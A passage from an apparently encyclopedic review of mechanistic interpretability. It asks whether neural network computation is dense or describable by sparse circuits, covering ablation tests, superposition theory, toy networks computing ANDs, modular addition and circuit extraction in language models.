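# Whether neural network computation is dense and resists description by sparse circuits

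## What it means to call a computation dense or sparse

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the mechanisms inside it. Training, not a programmer, sets the numbers (weights) that make up a network, so nobody knows in advance how it arrives at its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

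Much of this work looks for small circuits, meaning a few parts of a network, joined by a few connections, that produce a particular behaviour. Critics argue that an output is often the sum of many weak contributions, none of which matters much alone, and that a small circuit then misdescribes the network. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, because researchers do not always count the same things when they call a computation "dense" or "sparse".

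### The transformer as a running sum

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. At the start, this vector encodes only the token and its place in the text. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, following Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

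Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers add to the stream. A head copies information from earlier positions to later ones. An MLP layer works on each position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and adds a multiple of the result back to the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers in this field usually study, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

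Since the stream is a sum, each logit is very nearly a sum too, although layer normalisation, a rescaling step before the output, makes the terms depend slightly on one another. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer without that step, so its logits are exact sums. Their model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Three paths feed the logits, and none ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token favours " Mrs", the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". "E" gets the highest total because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly high.

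### Circuits and the tests for them

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat a model as a computational graph whose nodes are terms of the computation (heads, neurons, embeddings) and whose edges carry one node's output into another. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their test case was indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. They built prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7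 per cent accuracy for the same model on IOI, presumably because it uses a different scoring rule or different prompts.

To learn which nodes matter, researchers ablate them by replacing a node's output with something uninformative and measuring how the score changes. Zero ablation sets the output to 0. Wang and colleagues found it noisy, perhaps because later nodes rely on the usual output as a constant offset, so a zero disrupts them for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation uses the node's average output over a reference set of inputs, which removes only what varies across the set. Researchers can also substitute the node's output from a second prompt, which is usually called patching.

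The choice of reference affects the size of a circuit. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so an ablated head still carries the information that a name belongs in a certain place. The circuit can therefore leave out the components that recognise the type of sentence. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, average over general pretraining text instead, so the circuit has to include more of the computation.

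A proposed circuit C is evaluated against the full model M on three criteria. F denotes the average logit difference of the part of the model that remains after ablation.

- Faithfulness asks that |F(M) − F(C)| be small. For the IOI circuit the gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87 per cent of the model's score.
- Completeness asks that nothing important lie outside the circuit. In its simplest form, ablating the whole circuit should remove the behaviour. Wang and colleagues ask for more: for every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, so that circuit and model react alike to the same damage.
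- Minimality asks that every node v be needed, meaning that for some subset K the value |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Researchers test circuits for completeness because models can contain redundant mechanisms. If a model runs two identical subcircuits in parallel and either one suffices, each is faithful alone, but a researcher who finds only one has missed half the mechanism. The IOI circuit has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. When they searched for the most damaging subsets K, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original score, so their circuit failed the strictest form of the completeness test.

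They also found that ablating any single MLP layer except the first left the model good at the task, but ablating all eleven MLP layers after the first made the task impossible. These eleven layers form a population, a set of parts that are each weak or dispensable but necessary together. A search that tests parts one at a time would discard all of them.

### Choosing what to count

A researcher can measure sparsity by counting heads, neurons, weights or less visible units such as features. Neurons are an awkward unit because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that this happens through superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of German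 text.

The smallest example in *Toy Models of Superposition* stores five features in two numbers. When the features are often active, the trained model keeps the two most important ones, at right angles, and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, it keeps four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon. Packing features this way causes interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, so it helps only because the features are seldom active together. A layer may also compute on features packed in this way, reusing its neurons across operations that rarely coincide, which is called computation in superposition.

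If superposition is common, the natural units are directions rather than neurons. Sparse autoencoders are small auxiliary networks that look for these directions by rebuilding a layer's activity from a large dictionary of them, using only a few at a time. This dictionary may not always be a better choice than neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features do.

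### Parts, connections and length of description

"Dense" can mean that many parts contribute to an output. This is the usual sense in ablation studies, which count the nodes that one must keep.

Sparsity can also refer to connections. Twenty nodes in a chain have 19 edges, while twenty nodes that each feed all the later ones have 190. In an ordinary network each neuron connects to thousands of others, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), and a list of active neurons doesn't show which of those connections matter. Gao and colleagues therefore count edges, which they define as nonzero entries in a weight matrix. A model with very sparse connections can still have much denser activations. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, but up to one activation in four is.

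Finally, calling a computation sparse can mean that its full description is short. Naming k items out of N takes roughly k × log₂N bits, so naming ten parts takes about 100 bits if the list has 1,000 entries and about 200 if it has a million. The description must also say what each part does. A hundred neurons that follow a single rule (neuron k fires when the number in the prompt exceeds k) have a short description despite being many parts. A computation with few active parts can also have a long description. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a learned dictionary, made ever larger and sparser, ends up with one entry per data point, so that exactly one part is active on any input and the dictionary explains nothing. For this reason they mention description length as a possibly better target than sparsity.

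### Sparse on one input, sparse over all inputs

Whether a computation counts as sparse also depends on the range of inputs considered. Neurons that process German aren't needed for French text, so a network may use few of its parts on each sentence but a great many over a whole library. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a toy model in which each column of a weight matrix stores one feature. Ablating a column has almost no effect on the output when its feature is absent from the input, but every column is necessary for some input. Parameter decomposition methods, including the adversarial parameter decomposition developed by the company Goodfire, split a model's weights into pieces, with the aim that only a small fraction are used on any one input.

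The forum post *Minimizing components used per input ≠Minimizing number of global components* argues against treating these as the same goal. Using few components on each input makes it possible to explain any one input briefly, but it doesn't make the whole model small. If a model has 10,000 features and 20 are active on each input, an explanation of one input lists 20 features, while an explanation of the model lists all 10,000 and the connections between them.

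Turner and colleagues measured how large a global account can be by rewriting their one-layer transformer as direct connections between interpretable units (tokens, positions, learned features and output logits). This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect raised the model's prediction loss by only about 0.01 nats, against a training loss of roughly 3.3. From a sample, they estimated that 2.4 per cent of the connections provide 90 per cent of the total benefit and 13.6 per cent provide 99 per cent. Even 2.4 per cent is about 8 million connections, more than the original model has parameters. Elhage and colleagues explain that global accounts matter to safety research because claims about what a model will never do must hold over the full range of inputs, and an account that fits only a narrow slice of them is unlikely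 to support such claims.

### A worked count

Suppose a model's score for the right answer is 10 and the score is a plain sum of parts. The table shows how many parts a researcher must keep, taking the largest first, for four ways of dividing the total into parts.

| Make-up of the score | Parts kept for 90% | Parts kept for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Three parts: 6, 3 and 1 | 2 | 3 |
| One hundred parts of 0.1 | 90 | 99 |
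| One part of 5 and fifty of 0.1 | 41 | 50 |
| One hundred parts of 0.1, all writing along one direction, with the direction as the unit | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows are clear cases of sparse and dense computation, respectively. The third looks sparse at a threshold of 50 per cent, where one part is enough, and dense at 90 per cent. A circuit's size therefore means little unless we also know what share of the score it recovers.

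The last row describes the same model as the second row, but with a different unit. Each of the hundred neurons adds 0.1 times the same vector to the residual stream, so the stream receives 10 times that vector, and a researcher who treats its direction as the unit has one part to report. If all the neurons fire under the same condition, one description covers them. If each responds to a different pattern in the input, the single node has 100 incoming edges, and the description is about as long as before. Gao and colleagues occasionally merged nodes that seemed redundant in their own circuits. They judged this harmless in their case but warn that it can hide superposition.

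Cancellation is a further complication. Wang and colleagues found heads that push against the right answer. Suppose sixty neurons each contribute +0.3 and forty each contribute −0.2, which again gives 10. Thirty of the positive neurons add up to 9, so a circuit of those thirty recovers 90 per cent of the output. It also does well on the other criteria. Because the output is a pure sum, removing the same neurons from the circuit and the model leaves the gap between them at 1, and each neuron accounts for 3 per cent of the score, compared with about 1 per cent for the weakest heads in the IOI circuit. But the circuit leaves out seventy neurons that affect the output, thirty that add 9 and forty that subtract 8. On an input where these no longer offset each other, the circuit would give the wrong prediction.

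### The objection and the hidden sparse network

The connectionists of the 1980s, who modelled thought with networks of simple units, held that a network's concepts need not correspond to single units (the usual references are Hinton 1981 and Smolensky 1986). Elhage and colleagues compare ways to represent sixteen items, four shapes in four colours. A local code gives each item its own neuron, so it uses sixteen neurons. A code with one neuron for each shape and one for each colour uses eight. A binary code uses four, but none of them stands for anything recognisable. The language of circuits is more recent. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks and that weights connect them into circuits that people can study and understand.

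Skeptics of small circuits see no reason to expect a model to use few parts on a given input. It may draw on hundreds of features, in the words of the forum post, "combining components together in a harmony to produce the output". If so, a method that searches for the fewest parts will return a short list without finding the mechanism. Another version of this view is that models may use ensembles of heuristics, many rules of thumb that each make the answers they fit slightly more likely. To answer 27 + 48, a model might use one neuron that raises the probability of every answer between 70 and 80, another that does the same for every answer ending in 5, and many more like them, so that 75 comes out most likely. The neurons add the two numbers collectively, and no single neuron or small group does so alone. A computation can be dense in this sense even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

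In the main reply, which comes from research on superposition, Elhage and colleagues suggest that the networks we observe are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, each feature must be spread over several neurons, and each neuron must serve several features. A researcher who counts neurons will then find many small contributions even when only a few features are involved. Gao and colleagues state the same hypothesis, describing a dense model as an approximation to a much larger, untangled sparse one. On this account, the hundred small terms in the worked example are real, but sparsity should be judged by counting features instead.

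The reply implies something its critics can test, because the known ways of packing more operations into a layer than it has neurons require that only a few be in use at once. But "few" is relative to the size of the network. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so a hidden network that performs several hundred operations at once might be sparse enough for superposition and still too dense for a person to understand.

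Features can be spread over many neurons without being in superposition. Elhage and colleagues note that a code can use every neuron on every input and still have no more features than dimensions. A change of axes would then recover the features, without any larger hidden network. The same researchers say it is very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real models, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful.

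Turner and colleagues show how hard it is to tell by counting whether a computation is dense or sparse. Their tiny transformer remained dense after they rewrote it in terms of learned features. They attribute this mainly to the choice of units, since the same model can be dense in one basis and sparse in another, and they expect a better basis to give a sparser description. They may be right, but a failed search cannot show that no such basis exists. Finding a sparse description would also prove little by itself, because a dictionary with one entry per data point always provides one. The hypothesis of a hidden sparse network is testable only if the network's description must also be short and hold on inputs that weren't used to find it.

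## What theory predicts and what small trained networks learn

The idea of a hidden sparse network rests on the claim that a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons only if few of those functions are in use at once. Theorists have studied this mainly through the logical AND of two features, which equals 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. A language model plausibly needs many ANDs. For example, GPT-2 stores different facts about Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps, so it has to respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together differently than to either name alone.

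### Packing many ANDs into few neurons

The neurons in this work are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which add a constant, the bias, to a weighted sum of their inputs and output the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute the AND of two features. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. At one neuron per pair, computing the AND of every pair takes 4,950 neurons for 100 features and about 500 billion for a million features.

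*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to compute the ANDs of pairs of features with fewer neurons. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, with weight 1 and bias −1, so it fires whenever at least two features in its subset are present. Many neurons read both feature 1 and feature 2, and the average output of those neurons approximates the AND of the two features. Some of these neurons also fire because of other features they read, but those features differ from neuron to neuron, so averaging reduces the errors.

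The dilution works only if few features are present. Suppose each such neuron takes input from features 1 and 2 and ten of the other 98. If features 1 and 2 and one more are present, about 10 per cent of these neurons take input from the extra feature, and the rest output exactly 1. If 50 of the 100 features are present, nearly every neuron takes input from several of them and fires whether or not features 1 and 2 are present.

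For a fixed number s of active features, Hänni and colleagues proved that the number of neurons n need only grow as a power of log m, where m is the number of features. If the features arrive in superposition, n must grow roughly as √m. These are statements about very large m. In the construction each neuron reads each feature with probability p = (log m)²/√n, and the error is on the order of s²p. With 100 features, bringing p down to 0.01 takes about 4.5 million neurons, far more than the 4,950 of the plain method. With a million features it takes about 360 million instead of 500 billion. (These figures use natural logarithms and ignore constant factors.)

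The construction is sparse in its weights as well as its features, because each neuron reads few features and each AND depends on about (log m)⁴ neurons. But Hänni and colleagues also proved that a layer with random, normally distributed weights, in which every neuron reads every feature, makes all the pairwise ANDs available to a suitable readout. In theory, then, few features must be active, but a single layer can have dense connections.

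If a layer with random weights already contains every AND, a researcher can train a probe (a simple classifier on the network's activity) to detect a combination of features that the network never uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain why probes find arbitrary combinations in language models, and they advise caution about how many sparse autoencoder features a model uses.

In a deep network, the small errors of one layer also feed into the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues insert a layer after each computing layer to reduce these errors. With the added layers, a network n neurons wide can imitate a sparse circuit of logic gates about n^1.5 wide, at any depth up to a polynomial in the circuit's width.

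### How much a network can compute

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a lower bound on the number of neurons a network needs for a given task. In its simplest form, the proof is a counting argument. If B bits describe a network's weights, the weights have at most 2^B settings, so the network can compute at most 2^B different functions. Rearranging m features into any chosen order requires m! different functions, so the weights need at least log₂(m!) bits, which is about m log m. A layer with n neurons in and n neurons out has n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least on the order of m log m.

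The bound implies that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, or about 100,000 for 1,000 neurons, ignoring the constant. It holds for any activation function, for networks that sometimes make mistakes, and even if only two features are ever active. It also applies to networks that must compute a chosen list of ANDs. Adler and Shavit construct a network for this task with on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons for m′ outputs, slightly more than their lower bound.

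Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing new ones. The number of features that n neurons can hold without computing on them grows exponentially with n. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore treats storing features and computing new ones as separate problems. So a dictionary with millions of entries may fairly describe what a layer stores but overstate what it computes.

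The neuron counts of Hänni and colleagues don't contradict the limit, though they appear to, because their network solves a different problem. It always computes the same function, the AND of every pair, so its weights don't have to specify which pairs matter. The counts also cover only the layer that computes the ANDs, not the readout, whose weights pick out each one.

Adler and Shavit can extend their construction to any number v of active features, but the network grows by a factor of about v·2^v·log m. The v·2^v part is 8 for two active features and 10,240 for ten. A more efficient construction may exist. However, they point out that a single layer that needed no sparsity and had even slightly fewer neurons than outputs would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a widely held hypothesis in complexity theory about how fast an algorithm can find two vectors at right angles in a large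 collection.

Adler and Shavit's construction depends on how many outputs each input affects, which they call feature influence. When influence is low, which they expect to be the usual case, the construction assigns each output a small group of neurons, called a channel, and routes the relevant inputs to it. Channels overlap, so neurons still serve many outputs. Adler and Shavit cite later work in which Adler and colleagues found such channels in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent.

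### Whole circuits in superposition

In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) generalised the idea from ANDs to arbitrary small networks. They found that a network holding T small networks, each with its own task, needs roughly k times their combined number of parameters if only k of them are in use on any input. Capacity thus depends on the number of weights, which grows as the square of the width at fixed depth, rather than on the number of neurons.

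Some of the mathematics was wrong. Noise grew too much from layer to layer, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a corrected construction. Suppose the large network is n neurons wide, each small circuit is w neurons wide, and s circuits are active at a time. The number of circuits the network can hold is then about

T ≈ n² / (s² · w²)

up to logarithmic factors, if the error must stay small on every input. If it need only be small on average, T can be s times larger.

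In the corrected construction, each circuit neuron has copies in several network neurons, and any two circuits share at most one network neuron. When a circuit runs, some of its signal leaks into inactive circuits that share neurons with it. Because the weights of those inactive circuits remain in the network, the leaked signal returns to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. Without suppression, this noise would grow by a factor of √(Tw/n) per layer, which is tenfold if the circuits together have 100 times as many neurons as the network.

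The ReLU suppresses most of the noise. A neuron that serves only inactive circuits receives a small noisy input below its threshold and outputs 0, so noise passes only through the neurons of active circuits. Because a connection that carries signal also carries noise, the follow-up post tentatively predicts that each circuit in any such network will use only a small share of the neurons. The prediction concerns connections and doesn't require most neurons to be silent. In GPT-2 about 20 per cent of MLP neurons are active at a time, much more than the construction would give, but pairs of active neurons can also combine into a flat response that blocks noise.

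*Rotations in Superposition* tests the framework on a network with hand-coded weights that performs many small rotations in superposition. With T circuits of width w in a network of width n, the framework held only when T(w/n)² was below about 0.004. The circuits' neurons outnumber the network's only if T is larger than n/w, so the network must be more than 250 times as wide as one circuit for any superposition to fit in this range. With ten times as many circuit neurons as network neurons, it must be more than 2,500 times as wide. The tested networks ran on a laptop, and their size left little room for such widths.

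### How many is "few"?

Skeptics of small circuits can accept all of this, because "few" here means few relative to the network's capacity. Without superposition, a layer of 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 small, has room for 768 circuits that use four neurons per layer. As a rough estimate from the formula above, superposition lets the layer hold more than 768 only while fewer than about 28 are active, if the output must be correct on every input. If errors need to be small only on average, several hundred can be active. Logarithmic factors lower both limits. But even 28 active circuits with four neurons in each of 12 layers use 1,344 circuit neurons on a single input, each with several copies, so a computation that is sparse in the theorists' sense can still have thousands of working parts.

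This strengthens the skeptics' case against searching for the fewest parts. They think an explanation involving all 144 heads of GPT-2 small might be correct, in which case failing to find a small circuit would show something true about the model. They also doubt that learned features would help where several heads act independently. Ten heads with two possible states each have 1,024 joint states, and a dictionary with one entry per joint state would double in size with each additional head.

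The theory supports the skeptics on the number of parts, but it also partly supports their opponents. In all the constructions for deep networks, each computation uses its own small set of neurons. Though these sets overlap, a researcher could in principle separate the computations. The two sides would disagree more sharply about a network in which each computation used every neuron.

### A trained network that uses every neuron

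Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found such a network through training. His model has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and exactly three are active in the standard setting. A layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons reads them, and a second set of weights, the readout, must produce the AND of every pair. Newgas deliberately made the readout large, with about 10 million weights against 100,000 in the first layer, so that the number of neurons is what limits the model. Both inputs in a pair are usually 0, so he weighted the training loss to count pairs with zero, one and two active inputs equally.

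Unlike the sparse construction, the trained model has no negligible weights, so every input affects every neuron. The weights into each neuron take only two values, u and l, in no visible pattern. Typical values are u = 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and l = −0.25 for the rest, so the average weight is close to zero.

To see how this produces an AND, pick two inputs, v₁ and v₂. Each neuron falls into one of four classes according to its weights for these two:

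- Class A has the upper weight for both, which happens for 0.75² or about 56 per cent of neurons.
- Class B1 has the upper weight for v₁ and the lower for v₂ (19 per cent).
- Class B2 has the lower weight for v₁ and the upper for v₂ (19 per cent).
- Class C has the lower weight for both (6 per cent).

With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring the other 98 inputs for now, a class A neuron outputs ReLU(0.1v₁ + 0.1v₂ + 0.05), which is 0.25 when both inputs are active. In that case a class B1 neuron gets 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.05 = −0.10 before the ReLU, so it outputs 0. The table gives all the outputs.

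| Neuron class | Both active | Only v₁ active | Only v₂ active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Class B1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Class B2 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Class C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Readout: 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is exactly the AND, and it comes entirely from the ReLU. Without the ReLU, the weights in A + C − B1 − B2 cancel for any input. With both inputs active, for example, the four sums are 0.25, −0.45, −0.10 and −0.10, so the combination would be 0.25 − 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0. The ReLU replaces the three negative sums with 0, leaving only the 0.25.

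Any of the other 98 inputs that are active add noise by pushing each neuron up or down at random. The readout reduces this noise by averaging over all the neurons in each class. Neurons in class C get the largest readout weights because that class is the smallest.

The same first layer works for any function of two inputs, not just AND. The table's rows for the four classes are linearly independent, so each function is a different combination of the same classes. For example, (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C) gives exclusive OR, which is 1 when exactly one input is active. Exclusive OR needs larger readout weights than AND, and Newgas suggests that training would therefore tend to favour simpler functions. The method extends to three inputs, with eight classes, but the error grows quickly.

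Each neuron belongs to some class for every pair, so every neuron contributes to all 4,950 outputs. Training produces this dense solution over a wide range of layer sizes, even with 4,950 neurons, which is enough to give each pair its own neuron and get every answer exactly right.

### Why training prefers the dense solution

Newgas estimates that, with n neurons and s active inputs, the noise variance of an output grows as s²/n in the dense network and as s/(√n · (log m)²) in the sparse construction. The dense network therefore has less noise as long as s grows more slowly than √n/(log m)². Each of its neurons is noisier because it receives every input, but the readout averages over many more neurons. Hänni and colleagues kept the noise of individual neurons low because that let them prove their error bound.

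These are growth rates, and Newgas says some steps in their derivation are not rigorous. The two designs are also hard to tell apart at the size of his experiment, 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, where each neuron in the sparse design reads each input with probability 0.67. That probability falls to 0.1 only at about 45,000 neurons. The experiment shows that training finds a dense solution in a small network, but the claim that a dense solution would beat a sparse one in a large network rests on the estimated growth rates.

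The training procedure also contributes. Newgas used weight decay, a standard penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours spreading a computation over many weights. A single weight of 1 has a penalty of 1, while a hundred weights of 0.01, which add up to the same total, have a combined penalty of 0.01. Developers of ordinary networks use weight decay too, so this effect isn't limited to the toy model. Random starting weights may matter as much. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, he got a similar pattern of readout weights, and the two-valued weights improved the loss by only a constant factor. He offers an alternative reading, that the result mainly shows that a layer of random directions already contains every logical function of a few sparse inputs.

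Ablation may not identify a unique circuit in the dense network. Because the variance falls in proportion to 1/n, a random tenth of the neurons, with suitably larger readout weights, would compute the same AND with about ten times the variance. If the faithfulness test tolerates that much noise, a circuit of 100 neurons will pass, and so will a different 100. Although neither set is the unique circuit, the whole mechanism has a short description: two weight values, random assignment, four classes and a formula.

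Activity still has to be sparse. From about ten active inputs out of 100, and especially with no more neurons than inputs, training starts to settle on cruder solutions. In some runs the output is roughly 0.4(v₁ + v₂), which gives 0.8 when both inputs are active and 0.4 when only one is. In others the first layer hardly moves from its starting values and only the readout learns much. With 50 active inputs and 100 neurons, class C disappears. Newgas's result agrees with the theory that few inputs can be active at once, but contradicts the further expectation that each output depends on few neurons.

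### Noise, depth and the choice of loss

That expectation may apply only to deeper networks. The noise described in *Circuits in Superposition 2* first appears in the second layer, so a network with one computing layer doesn't have to suppress it. A coauthor of that post trained one-layer toy networks and found, as Newgas did, that circuits didn't connect sparsely to neurons. When the inputs included noise like that reaching a later layer, the circuits did connect sparsely. These results are preliminary, but they suggest a plausible reason why Newgas's network, trained on clean inputs, was dense while the layers of a language model might not be.

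Researchers also disagree about which toy models compute in superposition. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues proposed a network that seems to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and they called this compressed computation. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) attributes this apparent result to a noisy residual connection that mixes the network's inputs. The connection in effect adds an unintended mixing matrix to the training targets. The network's advantage over one that computes just 50 of the functions grows with the size of this matrix and disappears without it.

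The criticism doesn't apply to Newgas's network, which has no residual connection. With fewer than 4,950 neurons, the network also computes more nonlinear functions than it has nonlinear units, which is the usual definition of computation in superposition and the one the critique uses. Newgas prefers the term compressed computation, because each input and output has its own dimension and only the neurons are fewer than the functions computed.

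Even without the residual connection, Braun's model didn't share its neurons among all 100 functions. It learned 50 well and ignored the other 50. It began to share neurons when researchers trained it on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Suppose the model can have either an error of 1 on half of the functions and no error on the rest, or an error of 0.8 on all of them. The squared errors add up to 50 and 64, so ignoring half gives the lower total. The fourth powers add up to 50 and about 41, so sharing gives the lower total.

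The network trained this way is sparse. Each function uses five to seven of the 50 neurons, and its pattern of neurons serves as a code word that the output weights decode. Given the code words, three numbers are enough to rebuild a network whose loss is only 13 per cent higher than the trained one's. *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* reports a similar result for a tiny network that must output short lists of tokens from a large vocabulary. Each token gets a sparse binary code, and the hidden layer approximately marks the union of the codes, much like a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that records a set by marking a few bits for each item. In *Computation in Superposition*, where the task is to recognise valid pairs of first and last names, the trained network only partly matches a handcrafted mechanism.

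Small networks learn both kinds of solution, and seemingly minor choices (the penalty on errors, noise on the inputs, the size of the readout) may determine which kind a network learns. Language models have many layers and are trained on very uneven data with a different loss from any of these small networks, so neither outcome is a safe guess for them.

### Modular addition

Unlike the tasks so far, which involve many unrelated functions with few in use at once, modular addition is a single function that is always in use. The network receives two numbers a and b and must output their sum modulo a number P. On a clock face, for example, 9 + 5 is 2, because P is 12. Small networks trained on this task are a standard example of a computation that looks dense when described in terms of neurons but simple when described in other units.

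A network can use waves to add two numbers a and b modulo P. For a frequency w = 2πk/P, where k is a whole number, the wave cos(wx) repeats every P steps, so it has the same value for numbers that differ by P. If the network scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), the correct c gets the highest score, 1.

One frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from its competitors. With P = 113 and k = 1, an answer off by one scores 0.998. With k = 14, an answer off by one scores only 0.712, but an answer off by eight scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of a full turn. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives the right answer 2, an answer off by eight about 1.90, and an answer off by one about 1.71. A few more frequencies widen the gap. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113 had learned this method,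 using a handful of frequencies.

The waves can be spread over any number of neurons. Suppose that each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU, which makes the algebra exact, and that it has two random phases, α and β. It computes

(cos(wa + α) + cos(wb + β))²

and adds its output to the score of every answer c with weight cos(wc + α + β). Expanding the square gives several terms, most of which depend on the phases after the multiplication by the output weight and average to zero over many neurons. The one that survives is ½cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the score the network needs.

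Every neuron in this scheme contributes to all 113 answers, and none is dedicated to a single answer. Removing one changes every score slightly. The computation is dense when described in terms of neurons, but it uses only a few frequencies. Naming five of the 56 distinct frequencies for P = 113 takes about 22 bits, and the rule that combines them fits on one line.

The network doesn't use superposition, since five frequencies need at most a few dozen directions and the network can have hundreds of neurons. Describing the computation in terms of waves instead of neurons is enough to make the description sparse. These units were easy to find because mathematicians have long known that waves are the natural units for modular arithmetic. For most behaviours of a language model, including ordinary addition, nobody knows the right units in advance.

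### From toy networks to language models

Toy networks are good at disproving general claims. One trained network in which every neuron contributes to every output is enough to show that training doesn't always produce separate small circuits, and modular addition shows that a dense computation can be fully understood. Toy networks with known mechanisms can also be used to test interpretability tools, as Newgas proposes for his circuit. A method that reports a dozen neurons as the mechanism for one of his ANDs is wrong, even if those neurons closely reproduce the network's output.

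These results can't show how common either kind of computation is, because the researcher decides how many features are active. Hänni and colleagues consider it open whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse, and they mention that models may partly use combinations of dense features instead. Bushnaq and Mendel likewise say it is unknown whether real data are sparse in the way that would encourage such circuits. The features in the toy inputs are also independent, while those in real text are not, since a page that mentions a court probably mentions a judge. Features that tend to occur together interfere more, so a network might gain from using separate neurons for them, as the follow-up by Bushnaq's group does within each circuit.

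Almost all of the small networks here consist only of MLP layers, so they don't bear on attention heads, which the best-known circuits contain. Even for MLPs, there is little evidence from real models. Hänni and colleagues point to experiments on GPT-2 small in which slight changes to the activations hardly affected the output, while larger changes did. They would expect this pattern if the model cleans up noise between layers, as the theory of deep computation in superposition requires, but they call it weak evidence.

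## How many parts a circuit needs in ordinary language models

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found their IOI circuit largely by hand, working back from the output of GPT-2 small. It contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which tests a model's connections one at a time and deletes those that barely affect the score. Researchers have since built faster methods and applied them to models with billions of parameters. The circuits they report range from about 200 neurons to half of a model's connections, and much of that range comes from differences in how researchers count.

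### From a trained model to a circuit

Extraction starts with the model's computational graph, usually with heads and MLP layers as nodes. GPT-2 small has 156 such nodes and 32,491 edges. The edge count is high because each head has three separate inputs, two that determine which positions it attends to and one that determines what it copies. Heads receive 31,320 of the edges, MLP layers 1,014 and the final output 157. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers of 32 heads, has about 1.59 million edges counted the same way.

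Next, the researcher chooses a task and pairs each prompt with a contrast prompt that changes the answer but little else:

- For IOI, Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, swaps the two names.
- For gender, Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, replace the subject of a sentence with one of the opposite gender and look at the pronoun or gender word that the model predicts.
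- For animacy, the difference between living and lifeless things, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, pair "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, with "The victim was blinded by the", which fits an object or event.
- For proteins, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, use models that read amino acids instead of words. The model fills in a hidden amino acid in a segment that occurs twice, and the contrast sequence alters the other copy.

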